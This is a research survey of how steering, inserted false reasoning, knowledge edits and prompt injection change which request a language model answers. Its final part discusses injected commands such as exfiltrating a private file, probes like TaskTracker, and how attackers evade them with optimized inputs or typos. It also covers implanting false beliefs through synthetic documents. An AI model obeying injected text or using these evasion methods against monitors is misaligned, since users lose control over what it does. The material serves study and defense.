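| How the options changed | Conclusion matched the reasoning, GPQA | Conclusion matched the reasoning, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
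| New letters, presented as a routine check | 29–46% | 24–52% |
| New letters, presented as a correction | 40–69% | 49–80% |
| Average of all four kinds of false step | 46–58% | 49–68% |

In one failure, the model QwQ rejected a supposed correction in writing but still changed its answer from C to B. In another, it went back to the old answer letters without saying so or objecting to the new ones. A reader of either trace could easily have misjudged which version of the question the model was answering.

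Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted text about a slightly different question into models' reasoning. For example, when the problem was to find p(8) for a polynomial p of degree 5, they inserted a calculation of p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3. When asked directly, the models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, could usually tell that such text addressed a different question, but they often failed to recover when it appeared in their own reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete solution to the wrong question helped considerably, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

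The 70B model sometimes detected that the inserted text was about an unrelated problem. In one trace, it wrote "I must have misread it", although Yang and colleagues had inserted the wrong problem. They also inspected 30 traces in which the model failed to recover. In 29 of these, it stopped at least once to check its work, but it checked only its solution to the wrong problem. A phrase like "wait, let me check" is therefore not evidence that the model has gone back to the user's question.

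The effect of a false reasoning step on the answer depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered single steps in correct reasoning. Gemma 2 9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. In the other cases, it ignored or corrected the altered step. So on an easy question, a steered model could write a false version of the request without using it to reach the answer.

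Unsteered models also misstate problems. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave six reasoning models puzzles about colouring the points of a network. All six sometimes invented connections that weren't in the prompt, and for some models these invented connections explained the vast majority of wrong answers. An engineer who finds misstated requests in a steered model's reasoning therefore needs to know how often the unsteered model makes the same mistakes.

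### Faithful to the computation or to the request

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Instruction fidelity is a separate property: whether the output does what the user asked. If a model given the inputs 3 and 4 reads "multiply" as "add" and writes "the function adds its inputs, so the answer is 7", its reasoning is faithful, but its output fails to carry out the request. A model that recalls the answer 12 and then writes out a multiplication it never used gives the user what they asked for, with an unfaithful explanation.

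Unfaithful explanations also occur without steering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini rationalised its answers after the fact in 13% of cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning in 0.04%. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that written reasoning can influence a model's answer without being faithful. Jia and Mu make the same distinction and say that their tests measure only the text's influence.

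Faithful reasoning would make it easier to spot when steering has changed a model's understanding of a request, since a reader could compare the model's account of the task with the prompt. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to produce faithful reasoning by steering. They gave models questions that contained a cue and measured how often the models acknowledged the cue in their reasoning. Steering reliably increased acknowledgment only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models they tested. They also consider the possibility that steering makes the cue more prominent to the model, which would then mention the cue more often partly because it relied on it more.

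## Does knowledge editing change how later questions are read?

An engineer who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York wants to change only its answer about where the tower is. Edited models often answer other questions about the tower differently too. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York".

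That would be a sensible answer to a question about the tower's location, so the edit may have changed how the model reads questions about the tower. Or the edit may have made "New York" so probable that the model outputs it whatever the question is, which would be a pushed answer.

### How ROME edits a fact

Researchers who edit models write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "the Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is "is located in" and the object is Paris. The subject and relation make up the question, and the object is the answer. An edit replaces the answer without changing the question.

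Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, and most later methods of this kind build on it. ROME treats the MLP in a layer as a lookup table. The MLP's first weight matrix produces a vector k, called the key, which identifies the subject. Its second matrix, W, turns the key into a vector v, called the value, which carries facts about the subject into the residual stream:

v = Wk

The edit takes two steps, which Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe as an unusual kind of fine-tuning. The first step leaves the weights alone. The engineer gives the model the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in" and chooses one MLP, which in GPT-J is in the fifth layer. Gradient descent then searches for a new value, v*, at the last token of the subject ("Tower"). The search minimises this quantity:

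−log P("New York" after "Eiffel Tower is located in") + ω × (change in predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a")

The first term shrinks as "New York" becomes more probable. The second term penalizes changes in what kind of thing the model treats the tower as, and ω sets the weight of that penalty.

The second step changes W so that the tower's key, k*, produces v*. In its simplest form, the new matrix is:

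Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀk*)

This edit shifts the value for any key k by (v* − Wk*), multiplied by the overlap (k*ᵀk) ÷ (k*ᵀk*). Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0), its old value is (2, 1) and v* is (0, 6). The tower's key has an overlap of 1, so its value moves by the full (−2, 5), to (0, 6). If the Louvre's key is (0.1, 1), the overlap is 0.1, and the Louvre's value moves by only (−0.2, 0.5). ROME's full formula also uses statistics from ordinary text to change the values of other keys as little as possible.

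The relation helped to determine v* in the first step but isn't used in the second. Once W has changed, the tower's key alone triggers the new value. In an ordinary language model, unlike the diffusion model studied by Guo and colleagues, later words can't affect the activations at earlier ones, so the activations at "Tower" are identical in "Eiffel Tower is located in" and "Eiffel Tower is painted". In "The color of Eiffel Tower is", the word "color" comes first and could alter the key slightly, but the search for v* puts various random openings before the prompt so that the edit will work in any context.

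The later layers therefore have to use the rest of the prompt to determine whether the new value is relevant, and the search barely tests whether they can. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two rules fit such an edit equally well: "when asked where the tower is, answer New York" and "whenever the tower appears, answer New York". Steering vectors have the same non-identifiability problem.

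### The color of the Eiffel Tower

Wang and colleagues made 1,683 edits, one at a time, and then asked about other properties of the edited subjects. Their relation score is the percentage of these questions for which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new object. They compared ROME with MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and PMET, a later variant. These are the results for GPT-J:

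| Test | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question: new object beats old one | 20.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Same relation, different subject: true answer beats new object | 82.4% | 80.3% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| Same subject, different relation: true answer beats new object (relation score) | 79.7% | 11.9% | 25.8% | 27.7% |

The edits look excellent in the first two rows because the model gives the edited location for the Eiffel Tower and still gives the correct one for the Louvre. The damage shows only in the last row, which many evaluations leave out.

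After a ROME edit, the new object had an average probability of 48.4% on these questions, against 3.3% for the true answer, so the low relation score doesn't reflect narrow losses. The relation score also fell in a newer model, Llama 3 8B, from 92.7% to 29.4% with ROME and to 17.4% with MEMIT.

The edit can also worsen answers about other subjects when the prompt mentions the edited one. Wang and colleagues placed a sentence stating the edited fact ("Eiffel Tower is located in New York") before a question about a different landmark. GPT-J preferred the true answer 62.0% of the time before editing and 30.4% after a ROME edit. The unedited model's score shows that the added sentence is distracting by itself, but editing roughly halved the success rate.

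### Attention drift

To find where these errors come from, Wang and colleagues copied parts of the edited model's computation into the unedited model. On the questions with a distracting sentence, the edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying in only the edited model's attention outputs from six middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points, even though ROME had not changed any attention weights.

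Editing changed how much attention a token gives to earlier tokens, which the model recomputes for each prompt. After an edit, the last token of the question attended too much to the edited subject. Wang and colleagues call this attention drift.

A head's attention to all available tokens adds up to 100%, so extra attention to one leaves less for the others. Suppose a head normally gives 40% of its attention to "Tower" and 30% to "color". If an edit raises the share for "Tower" to 90%, "color" can get at most 10%.

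For each question, Wang and colleagues measured how far the attention had moved, using KL divergence summed over heads and layers. On questions about other relations, this drift correlated at 0.62 with the probability of the new object. The largest change in attention to the subject's last token correlated at 0.53 with the error, compared with 0.42 for changes in attention to the other tokens.

They also restored the original attention by running the unedited model on each question, saving its attention shares and putting them into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. On one of their two tests, this raised the probability of the true answer by 28.6% and lowered that of the new object by 54.0%. On the other, it made the true answer about eight times as probable and lowered the probability of the new object by 89.6%.

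So attention drift causes much of the error, but the result is compatible with both explanations. Restoring the original attention shares gives "color" its usual influence, which would help if the model had been ignoring the relation. It also reduces how much the last token draws from "Tower", where the edit placed the vector that favors "New York". The higher correlation for the subject's token gives some support to the second explanation, because it suggests that information from the subject matters more than information missed elsewhere, but the difference between 0.53 and 0.42 is too small to settle the question.

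An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the edited model's attention shares and restoring only the information that the "Tower" token sends. If the model had lost track of "color", it should still struggle to name a color. If the new value were too strong, the right color should return.

Wang and colleagues also applied the repair during editing by penalising any v* that makes a head attend to the subject more than any head in that layer did before the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, this raised the relation score from 11.9% to 27.8%, and the edits still worked 99.8% of the time. But on most questions about the subject's other properties, the model still ranked the new object above the true answer.

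### Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, October 2024) described the same kind of error a few months before the work on attention drift, and called it editing overfit. In its example, an engineer edits a model to name Steve Jobs instead of Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the model answers "Steve Jobs".

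Zhang and colleagues built a set of tests, EVOKE, to find which questions trigger the error. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the new object, which is a wrong answer to all three kinds of question.

| Question after the edit | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different relation ("When was Microsoft founded?") | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| Different subject, same relation ("Who is the founder of Amazon?") | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
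| Two steps ("Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?") | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% |

The new object follows the subject far more than the relation, as we would expect from an edit that the subject's key triggers.

If Jobs founded Microsoft, the correct answer to a two-step question about where Microsoft's founder studied is Reed College, where Jobs studied, and the old answer is Harvard, where Gates studied. Across the two-step questions, ROME edits raised the average probability of the correct new answer from 5.2% to 18.0%. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 80.9% of cases, up from 30.7%.

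A model that treated the question as "Who founded Microsoft?" would have no reason to favor Reed College over Harvard. The edited model seems to have recognized that the question was about a college and applied the new fact to it. But the correct answer beat "Steve Jobs" in only 34.9% of cases, because the edit had made that name so probable. At least for these questions, the edit's push towards the new object explains the errors better than a changed reading does. These are averages over many questions, so the model might still have misread some of them.

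### When the question says "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, added the word "not" to prompts about edited facts. One edit changed a model's answer for the mother language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The edited model then often completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

They tested nine editing methods on two models and four datasets, making 2,000 edits to a model in batches of 100. They also reversed the experiment, using "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" as the edit and then asking what her mother language *is*. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, as the percentage of replies that exactly matched the new object:

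| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. That is too strong for the middle column, where Llama 3's error rate on Wiki-CounterFact was between 4% and 8% for every method. The column is also hard to interpret because the main results don't include the corresponding figures for an unedited model. An unedited model could complete the negated sentence with "English" and be right, because Darrieux's mother tongue is not English.

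The last column doesn't have this problem. An edit that denies Darrieux's mother language is English gives the model no reason to start saying that it is. Yet after MEMIT edits, the model gave the denied answer in about four-fifths of cases on three of the datasets. This happens because the search rewards any value at "Darrieux" that makes "English" more probable at the end of the prompt, and the word "not" comes after "Darrieux". The edit can therefore strengthen the link between the name and the language without recording that the sentence was a denial.

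Liu and colleagues' second test comes closer to distinguishing an edit that changes a fact from one that only makes a word more likely. They gave the edited model the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and asked whether it was true or false. If the edit changed the fact, the model should answer "true". Making the word "English" more likely wouldn't lead to that answer, because "English" is no longer a possible answer. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they changed the meanings of the letters in a multiple-choice question.

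With MEMIT on Qwen2.5, success on Multi-CounterFact fell from 93.4% when the model had to produce the new object to 37.3% when it had to judge whether the statement was true. On ZsRE, it fell from 96.5% to 48.8%. Success was lower on the true-or-false version in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and dataset. Some of that drop may come from the change of task, but accuracy well below 50% suggests that the models often still judged by the old fact, even when the edit had changed the answer they produced.

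### Is the relation lost or outweighed?

If the problem is that an edit pushes the model toward the edited fact, the edit should be unusually strong, and weakening it should help. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave an average probability of 0.49 to facts learned in training, 0.77 to facts edited with MEMIT, and 0.99 to facts edited with EMMET, a version of ROME that makes many edits at once. The altered matrices also grew over thousands of edits, reaching more than ten times their original size with MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues argue that this growth lets the edited layers override information from the rest of the model.

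Ye, Yang and colleagues traced part of the excess to the learning rate used in the search for v*. Most methods had copied a rate of 0.5 from ROME and MEMIT, which makes the search take very large steps and produce vectors far longer than the model's natural ones. The software then shortens them, but not to a normal length. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the vectors back into the normal range. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone reduced overfitting more than the three extra constraints that Zhang and colleagues had designed for the purpose.

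If a model answers more questions correctly when the edit is gentler, it must still have had access to what those questions asked. This favors the push, but a very long vector could also cause the excess attention. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) supports that possibility. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times as large as usual, and attention contributions jumped in the layers after it. The two explanations may then describe one process, in which an oversized value draws attention to the subject, adds weight to "New York" and leaves less attention for "color".

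Holmov and colleagues argue that this over-attention is how ROME and MEMIT edits work, rather than a side effect. They trained a mask that sets about 10% of the edited layer's weights to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the same mask reversed 82% of ROME edits it hadn't been trained on and brought attention back down. When they kept the mask in place during editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, who limited the excess attention and lost almost none of their edits. Perhaps an edit needs some extra attention, but much less than ROME normally produces.

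Other evidence suggests later layers can use the relation when an edit requires it. An engineer may want to change what a model says about both Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. The two edits have the same subject and therefore nearly the same key. According to *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the MEMIT-Merge method resolves this conflict by searching for one value that satisfies both edits. This could work only if later layers still distinguished a question about the chief executive from one about the headquarters. The distinction is fragile, however, because the same paper finds that these edits fail when the user phrases the question as an instruction.

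The best evidence that edited models disregard part of a question comes from questions that specify a date. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) studied facts that change over time, editing the model at each update. When asked about different dates, the edited model always gave the most recent answer. For earlier dates, this was the right kind of answer but for the wrong year. The model may have ignored the date, or it may have read the date correctly but had older answers too weak to outweigh the newest one.

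The evidence for a push toward the new object is more direct than the evidence for a loss of the relation. The two-step questions show that edited models can use the relation even when they get the answer wrong, and the true-or-false test shows that the edit often fails to carry over to replies that don't contain the new object. Attention drift probably also causes some loss of the relation, but none of these studies separated that loss from the extra weight the drift gives to the new object.

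### Getting the old answer back

If an edit only outweighs the old fact, the old fact should still be in the model. In November 2026, Baser, Yeo and colleagues recovered old facts from edited models without changing the weights (*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*). They trained a prefix of 16 vectors, placed before the question where ordinary tokens would go, on 1,000 edited facts. They then tested it on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods.

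With the prefix, the edited model gave the same top answer as the unedited model for 80% of the test facts. Prefixes trained on one editing method also worked on others. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a chat window, recovered 49%.

The prefix comes before the subject, so it can change the subject's key. This can reduce the overlap between k and k* in the earlier formula, which weakens the edit. In models edited with MEMIT, Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The old answer then gained probability through the later layers, much as it does in an unedited model.

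However, the edit's contribution shrank by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit can't be the whole explanation. The prefixes also raised unedited models' average accuracy on factual questions from 35.8% to 55.1%, so they may work partly by improving recall in general. Baser and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish a causal mechanism.

Recovery means that the wording of a user's prompt can determine which version of a fact the model uses. The experiment measured whether the old answer came back, but it would be useful to know whether the same prefix also restores the answers to other questions about the subject. If weakening the edit brought back both the tower's old location and its color, that would be further evidence for a push.

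### Teaching a false fact more deeply

An edit could avoid the problem by making the new fact behave like the model's other knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief depth and tests whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

One of their false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how widely the model applies it, they ask for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. For the budget, the model has to work out from the temperature how quickly ovens wear out, and then estimate the cost.

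Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B:

- a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible
- AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME and MEMIT
- further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. The system prompt did well on related tasks, but the model tended to drop the claim when challenged. Training on documents usually did well on related tasks and held up to challenges. Most of the implanted facts persisted both under an instruction to answer from first principles and in a debate of several turns with another model. One trained model's reasoning trace described 350°F as common advice but still ended with 450°F.

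The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for single facts. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant detailed stories, so they had to break each one into many one-sentence edits. Training on documents also produced much less robust beliefs when the claims were blatantly false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In a smaller model, a classifier trained to find implanted falsehoods could tell most of them from true statements, and failed only on the most plausible ones.

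A model that uses the false temperature to estimate a budget is still answering the user's question, as with the false premises about Messi, but a model that gives "New York" for a color is not. Deeper training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep answering the question. Without precautions, the trained models brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by marking each synthetic document with a special tag and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. ROME uses no comparable examples to teach the model when the new fact is irrelevant.

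### Do edits still fail the test in 2026?

ROME and MEMIT date from 2022 and GPT-J is older, so better models might not have the problem. Ye, Yang and colleagues repeated the EVOKE tests in October 2026. The table shows the percentage of times the model preferred the new object to the correct answer when asked about another property of the edited subject.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
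| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 50.9% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3% | 67.3% | 75.3% |

Qwen3.5, the newest and most capable of the three models, did worst with both methods. Using a newer model doesn't solve the problem by itself, at least when the test is to complete a sentence.

Edited models do much better on two-step questions in a chat. Ye, Yang and colleagues asked the edited models these questions as a user would, and had another model score how well the replies agreed with the new fact. After editing with ROME, Qwen3.5 scored 65.8 out of 100, up from 6.4 before the edit. Of the replies, 57% got the top mark and 24% got zero.

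When Qwen3.5 answered correctly, it usually worked step by step. It might first write that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, then recall where Jobs went to college. The second step is a question about Jobs, and the edit isn't tied to him. Writing out the steps may therefore avoid the problem without solving it. When a user asks directly when Microsoft was founded, there is no such intermediate step. The chat scores cover only two-step questions, so they don't measure how often the model would still answer "Steve Jobs" to that question.

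Results from a different set of tests, RippleEdits, are less severe. One of its checks is called relation specificity, which *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates with the musician Prince. Editing the name of his sibling should not change the model's answers about his other relations. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edited versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 passed this check between 41% and 65% of the time, and edited diffusion models passed it between 51% and 73% of the time. Each figure covers only the edits that had worked in that model, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable with one another, let alone with the EVOKE results.

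Some newer methods try to control when an edit applies. In *REACT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) leave the model's weights unchanged and add a vector to its activations only when a classifier classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact. They report much less overfitting on nearly all of the EVOKE measures. However, the method relies on the classifier instead of the edited model to recognise the question, and a classifier error would still apply the new fact to the wrong question or withhold it from the right one.

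It is harder to judge the latest weight-editing methods because the usual scores don't measure this. On the ZsRE dataset, *MetaKE* (2026) uses a "standard triad" of tests: whether the edit works, whether it survives rewording, and whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. ROME passed similar tests on GPT-J while its relation score fell to 11.9%. An engineer can add questions about the same subject fairly easily, but choosing them by hand will miss side effects that only an automated search would find.

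## Does prompt injection change whose request the model thinks it is serving?

Prompt injection works through the text a model processes, but like steering, it can lead the model to give a competent answer to a request the user didn't make.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to write a poem about cats. A poem could get into the reply in three ways.

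| What happens | Who the model takes to have asked for the poem | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Misread source | The user | A poem |
| Obeying anyway | The web page | A poem |
| Added task | Either | A summary and a poem |

A prompt injection can get a model to write a poem in two ways. The model may mistake the injected text for the user's request, which changes its understanding of who is speaking. Or it may correctly identify the source and obey anyway, in which case the fault lies in which speakers it follows. The user sees the same poem in both cases.

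An added task is easier to overlook, especially if it is an action such as sending an email, because the user still gets the summary they asked for. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) planted instructions in passages that models used to answer questions. The models complied most often when they could follow the instruction and still answer the question. For one kind of mixed output, compliance approached 100% in all six models, and the result still looked like a valid answer. Greater capability didn't protect the models when the two tasks conflicted. In one such test, compliance rose from 26% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 95% in the largest.

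The source of an instruction doesn't always determine whether the model should follow it. If a user writes "follow the instructions in this document", obeying the document is what the user asked for. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which studies a defense against injection, excludes such cases for this reason. In the cases below, the user has not told the model to follow instructions in the outside text.

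### Measuring task drift

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "task drift" in *Get my drift?* for any departure from the user's instructions, even a harmless one, that outside text causes. They compare this definition to a rule in computer security that a region of memory may hold data or runnable code, but never both.

Their detector, TaskTracker, looks for drift before the model has written anything. It runs the model twice, once on the user's task alone and once on the task followed by the retrieved text. Both times, a template around the input asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and ends with the words "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". The model never gets to complete this priming sentence. TaskTracker records the activations at its last token, when the model is about to name its tasks, and subtracts one set from the other:

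activation delta = Act(user's task + retrieved text) − Act(user's task alone)

The subtraction removes much of what is particular to the user's task, so one detector can cover translation, summaries and questions. A linear probe then turns the delta into a probability:

p(injected instruction) = σ(w · delta + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the activations have only two numbers and are (4, 1) for the task alone, (5, 1) with a clean page and (5, 4) with an injected one. Subtracting the task-alone activations gives deltas of (1, 0) for the clean page and (1, 3) for the injected page. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −1.5 gives the clean page a probability of 0.18 and the injected page 0.82.

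Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes to distinguish ordinary paragraphs from paragraphs with a harmless extra task inserted. They then tested the probes on attacks absent from the training data, such as jailbreaks and malicious requests. For each of six models, the best probe scored above 0.99 ROC AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random injected input above a random clean one. Probes on the earliest layer scored only 0.62 to 0.83.

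The probes detected more than a change of topic. In one test on Phi-3, the user's question and the injected one were about the same paragraph, and the probes on the later layers still scored at least 0.99. In a harder version, the clean paragraphs contained the same questions as part of the prose, such as "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". Scores fell to about 0.6 for the probes on two early layers but stayed near 0.99 for those on the later layers. The activations in those later layers therefore distinguish a question that the text only mentions from one addressed to the model.

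### Drift without a change of task

*Get my drift?* itself provides the strongest reason to doubt that TaskTracker measures a change of task. Alongside the linear probe, Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a second detector that measures the distance between the two sets of activations. The distances were about the same whether or not the model had carried out the injected task, as judged by GPT-4.

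So a large delta is evidence that the model registered an instruction in the outside text, but it doesn't show whether the model followed it. We would expect a large delta whether the model mistakes the source of the instruction, recognizes the source but obeys anyway, treats the instruction as an added task, or notices it and ignores it.

But the signal depends on more than the presence of instructions. When Mixtral had to summarize old chatbot conversations, which are full of requests, the average distance was 1.15 if the prompt described the text only as a conversation. With a strong warning to ignore any instructions in the text, the distance fell to 0.54, about the same as for clean text (0.55). Perhaps the signal reflects whether the model treats the text as addressed to it, and later computation determines whether it obeys. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they don't know what the activations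 capture, but that they may reflect structural cues rather than the meaning of the task, since probes work on fairly early layers.

They also let models complete the priming sentence in words. The models often listed vague tasks, such as understanding the context, and sometimes invented instructions, so their written accounts of what they were about to do were a worse guide than their activations.

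### How the detector fares against attackers who adapt

Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two ways of disguising an injected task as part of the user's task. Neither brought the distances close to those for clean text, but later attackers had more success.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that several of the same researchers ran. The 839 participants knew which defenses they faced and tried to make an email assistant send a message that its user hadn't requested. On the most complex level with GPT-4o-mini, 44% of the teams that tried to beat TaskTracker succeeded, compared with 60% for a text classifier and 32% for a language model acting as judge. Across all levels, the teams that beat TaskTracker failed an average of 159 times first, compared with 89 for the classifier and 506 for the judge.

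The versions of TaskTracker listed in *LLMail-Inject* all use activations from Phi models. On the GPT-4o-mini levels, the probe was apparently measuring how a Phi model processed the email, rather than how GPT-4o-mini did. An attack could get past the probe because the two models processed the email differently, so we can't tell from these results how well a probe on the attacked model would have done.

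After the contest, the organizers replayed the attacks that had made the assistant use its email tool. TaskTracker caught 76% to 95% of those from the first phase, depending on which Phi model supplied the activations, and 90% to 99.8% of those from the second. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless synthetic emails.

Evading detection also seems to make an attack less effective. In the first phase, about 19% of the submissions that at least one detector caught had triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. The detectors may rely partly on the same signals that make a model obey, or blunt commands may be both easier to detect and harder for a model to ignore.

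Attackers with access to the probes evade them far more often. *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Jahed and Alouani, 2026) optimized inputs against five TaskTracker probes at once, and all five classified the input as clean 94% of the time on Phi-3 and 99.6% on Llama 3. Probes retrained on such inputs caught 80–100% of new ones, though this test covered only Phi-3. If the injected instructions still work on these inputs, the activations the probes rely on can change without changing what the model does.

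Ordinary typing errors can have a similar effect. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studied a related probe that checks users' own messages for malicious requests. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, about three typos per message cut the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, although the typos rarely changed what the message meant. The typos mostly disturbed the ten or so tokens that followed each one, and recording the activations a little later almost eliminated the loss. TaskTracker may be less exposed to this problem because its priming sentence also comes after the outside text.

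### Who does the model take to be speaking?

To tell whether a model misidentified the source of an injected instruction or identified it correctly and obeyed anyway, researchers need to measure who the model thinks wrote the text. Chat software marks each piece of text with a role label, such as system, user, assistant or tool output. Web pages and emails that a model retrieves usually arrive as tool output. Developers train models to follow the user's text and to treat tool output as information.

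Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measure this with role probes. In normal conversations, the label and the style of writing go together, so a probe trained on them might learn only that users ask questions. They instead took passages of ordinary web text and put each passage under every label in turn. The words were identical, so the probe could learn only what the label does to the activations. For each token t, with activations h, the probe gives a probability for every role:

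Userness(t) = P(user | h at token t)

They then measured the Userness of the users' text in 200 real conversations, first under the correct label and then with each entire conversation labeled as tool output.

| Model | Userness, labeled as user | Userness, labeled as tool output | Probability of "tool", labeled as tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
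| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the label determined the role, the middle column would be close to zero. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell use the term "role confusion" for a model representing text as coming from the speaker it resembles, even when the text is labeled as someone else's. They found the same for text in the style of a model's private reasoning. In one conversation about gardening, such text scored 85% as reasoning under the correct label, 83% with no labels and 85% when labeled as the user's.

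They conclude that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one. That slightly overstates the result in the table, because the wrong label did lower Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points. The probe also has to divide 100% among the roles it was trained on. It does this using the directions that best separated the labels on web text, so other parts of the activations could still record the true label.

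*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that models do carry some information of this kind. Each prompt contained a command, such as to add 24 and 76, that the user wanted the model either to carry out or to summarize as a note. A probe distinguished the two cases with a score of about 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between the command's role and its quotation marks after training the probe.

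These results are compatible because the probes measure different things. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the user's own words indicate what the command is for, and no label changes. But a user who asks for a summary of a web page has also indicated what the page is for. A model might therefore represent an injected command as user-like text and, elsewhere in its activations, as material to summarize. Whether the model misread the command's source or recognized it and obeyed anyway would then depend on which representation its later layers use.

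### Does role confusion cause injections to succeed?

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell next tested whether Userness predicts obedience. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They placed the same command in 212 different surroundings, which changed how strongly it registered as the user's. They measured Userness on the command's tokens, before the model replied. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

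Some of the surroundings might have worked better for other reasons, such as making the command look more official. To check, they fitted a logistic regression that also included the role each one suggested. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so among surroundings that suggest the same role, an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

This is good evidence that Userness predicts obedience, and it rules out the simplest alternative. It doesn't establish that Userness causes obedience, because the researchers changed the text, which can affect both. Surrounding text that makes a command look like the user's may also make it more prominent, or more like the commands the model obeyed in training.

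A second experiment, on attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, has the same limitation. When the researchers rewrote the imitated reasoning in plainer language but kept its argument, its average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29% in gpt-oss-20b, and the attacks' average success rate on six models fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which is what we would expect if the model took the text for conclusions it had already reached. But a model could also be bad at scrutinizing text in that style, whoever wrote it.

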